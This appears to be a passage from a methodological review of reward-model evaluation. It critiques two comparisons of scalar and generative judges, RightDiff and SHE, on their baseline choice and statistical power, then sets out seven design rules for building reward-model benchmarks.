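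*RightDiff* compares evaluators by having each choose the preferred responses for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, which needs choices rather than scores. Averaged over three measures from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the trained models scored 48.7 with the 8-billion-parameter RightDiff judge, 47.1 with a Skywork scalar model, 47.1 with the smaller RightDiff judge and 42.2 with ArmoRM. The Skywork model is the strongest scalar model in this comparison but is missing from the paper's accuracy table. Using it instead of ArmoRM as the baseline reduces the larger judge's lead from 6.5 points to 1.6. A language model also grades both tests, so a chatbot trained on a judge's choices might score higher because the judge and the grader favour similar responses.

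*SHE* (2025) compared scalar and generative reward models within one reinforcement learning pipeline for rating the relevance of search results in an online shop. On about 13,000 samples, the scalar model raised the system's macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives every category equal weight) by 0.27 points and the generative model by 0.62. A similar score on ordinary accuracy would have a standard error of almost 0.4 points with this many samples, so the 0.35-point difference is weak evidence that the generative model was better.

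### Design rules for a new benchmark

Builders can make most of these checks easy for their readers, and some of the rules below cost very little.

1. **Test a matched pair.** Train a scalar model and a judge from one base model on the same preference pairs, and report both with every version of the benchmark. Their gap will show how a change of design affects the comparison, even after the strongest models on the leaderboard have changed. One pair is a minimum, since the result may differ with the size of the model.
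2. **Decide how many items are needed before collecting them.** If two evaluators disagree about correctness on a share $D$ of items, a gap of $d$ is two standard errors wide when $n \approx 4D/d^2$. With $D = 0.25$, a gap of 4 points takes about 625 items and a gap of 2 points takes 2,500. To detect a 4-point tilt between two separate sets of items, each set needs about 1,250. Every domain that the builders plan to discuss by itself has to be large enough too.
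3. **Run one scoring script on every evaluator.** Copying scores from other papers brings in other weights and other rules for ties and response order. If builders have to copy a score, they should mark it and state how its source calculated it.
4. **Publish the output for every item.** For a judge, this means the verdict in each order, any ratings, and any blocked or unreadable answers. For a scalar model, it means the raw scores. Readers can then change the weights, apply another rule or run a paired test at no cost.
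5. **Vary the generator and the labeller on a subset.** A few hundred prompts with responses from a second model, and a few hundred pairs with labels from people or a program, are enough to reveal a large tilt. The pairs on which a judge and a scalar model disagree are the best ones to check by hand.
6. **Keep the discarded items.** Readers can then measure the filter's effect on the comparison.
7. **State the intended use and test both kinds in it.** For best-of-N sampling, this means choosing among responses from one realistic generator. For reinforcement learning, it means at least one training run with each evaluator of the matched pair, with the same budget for computation and a final grader that is related to neither.
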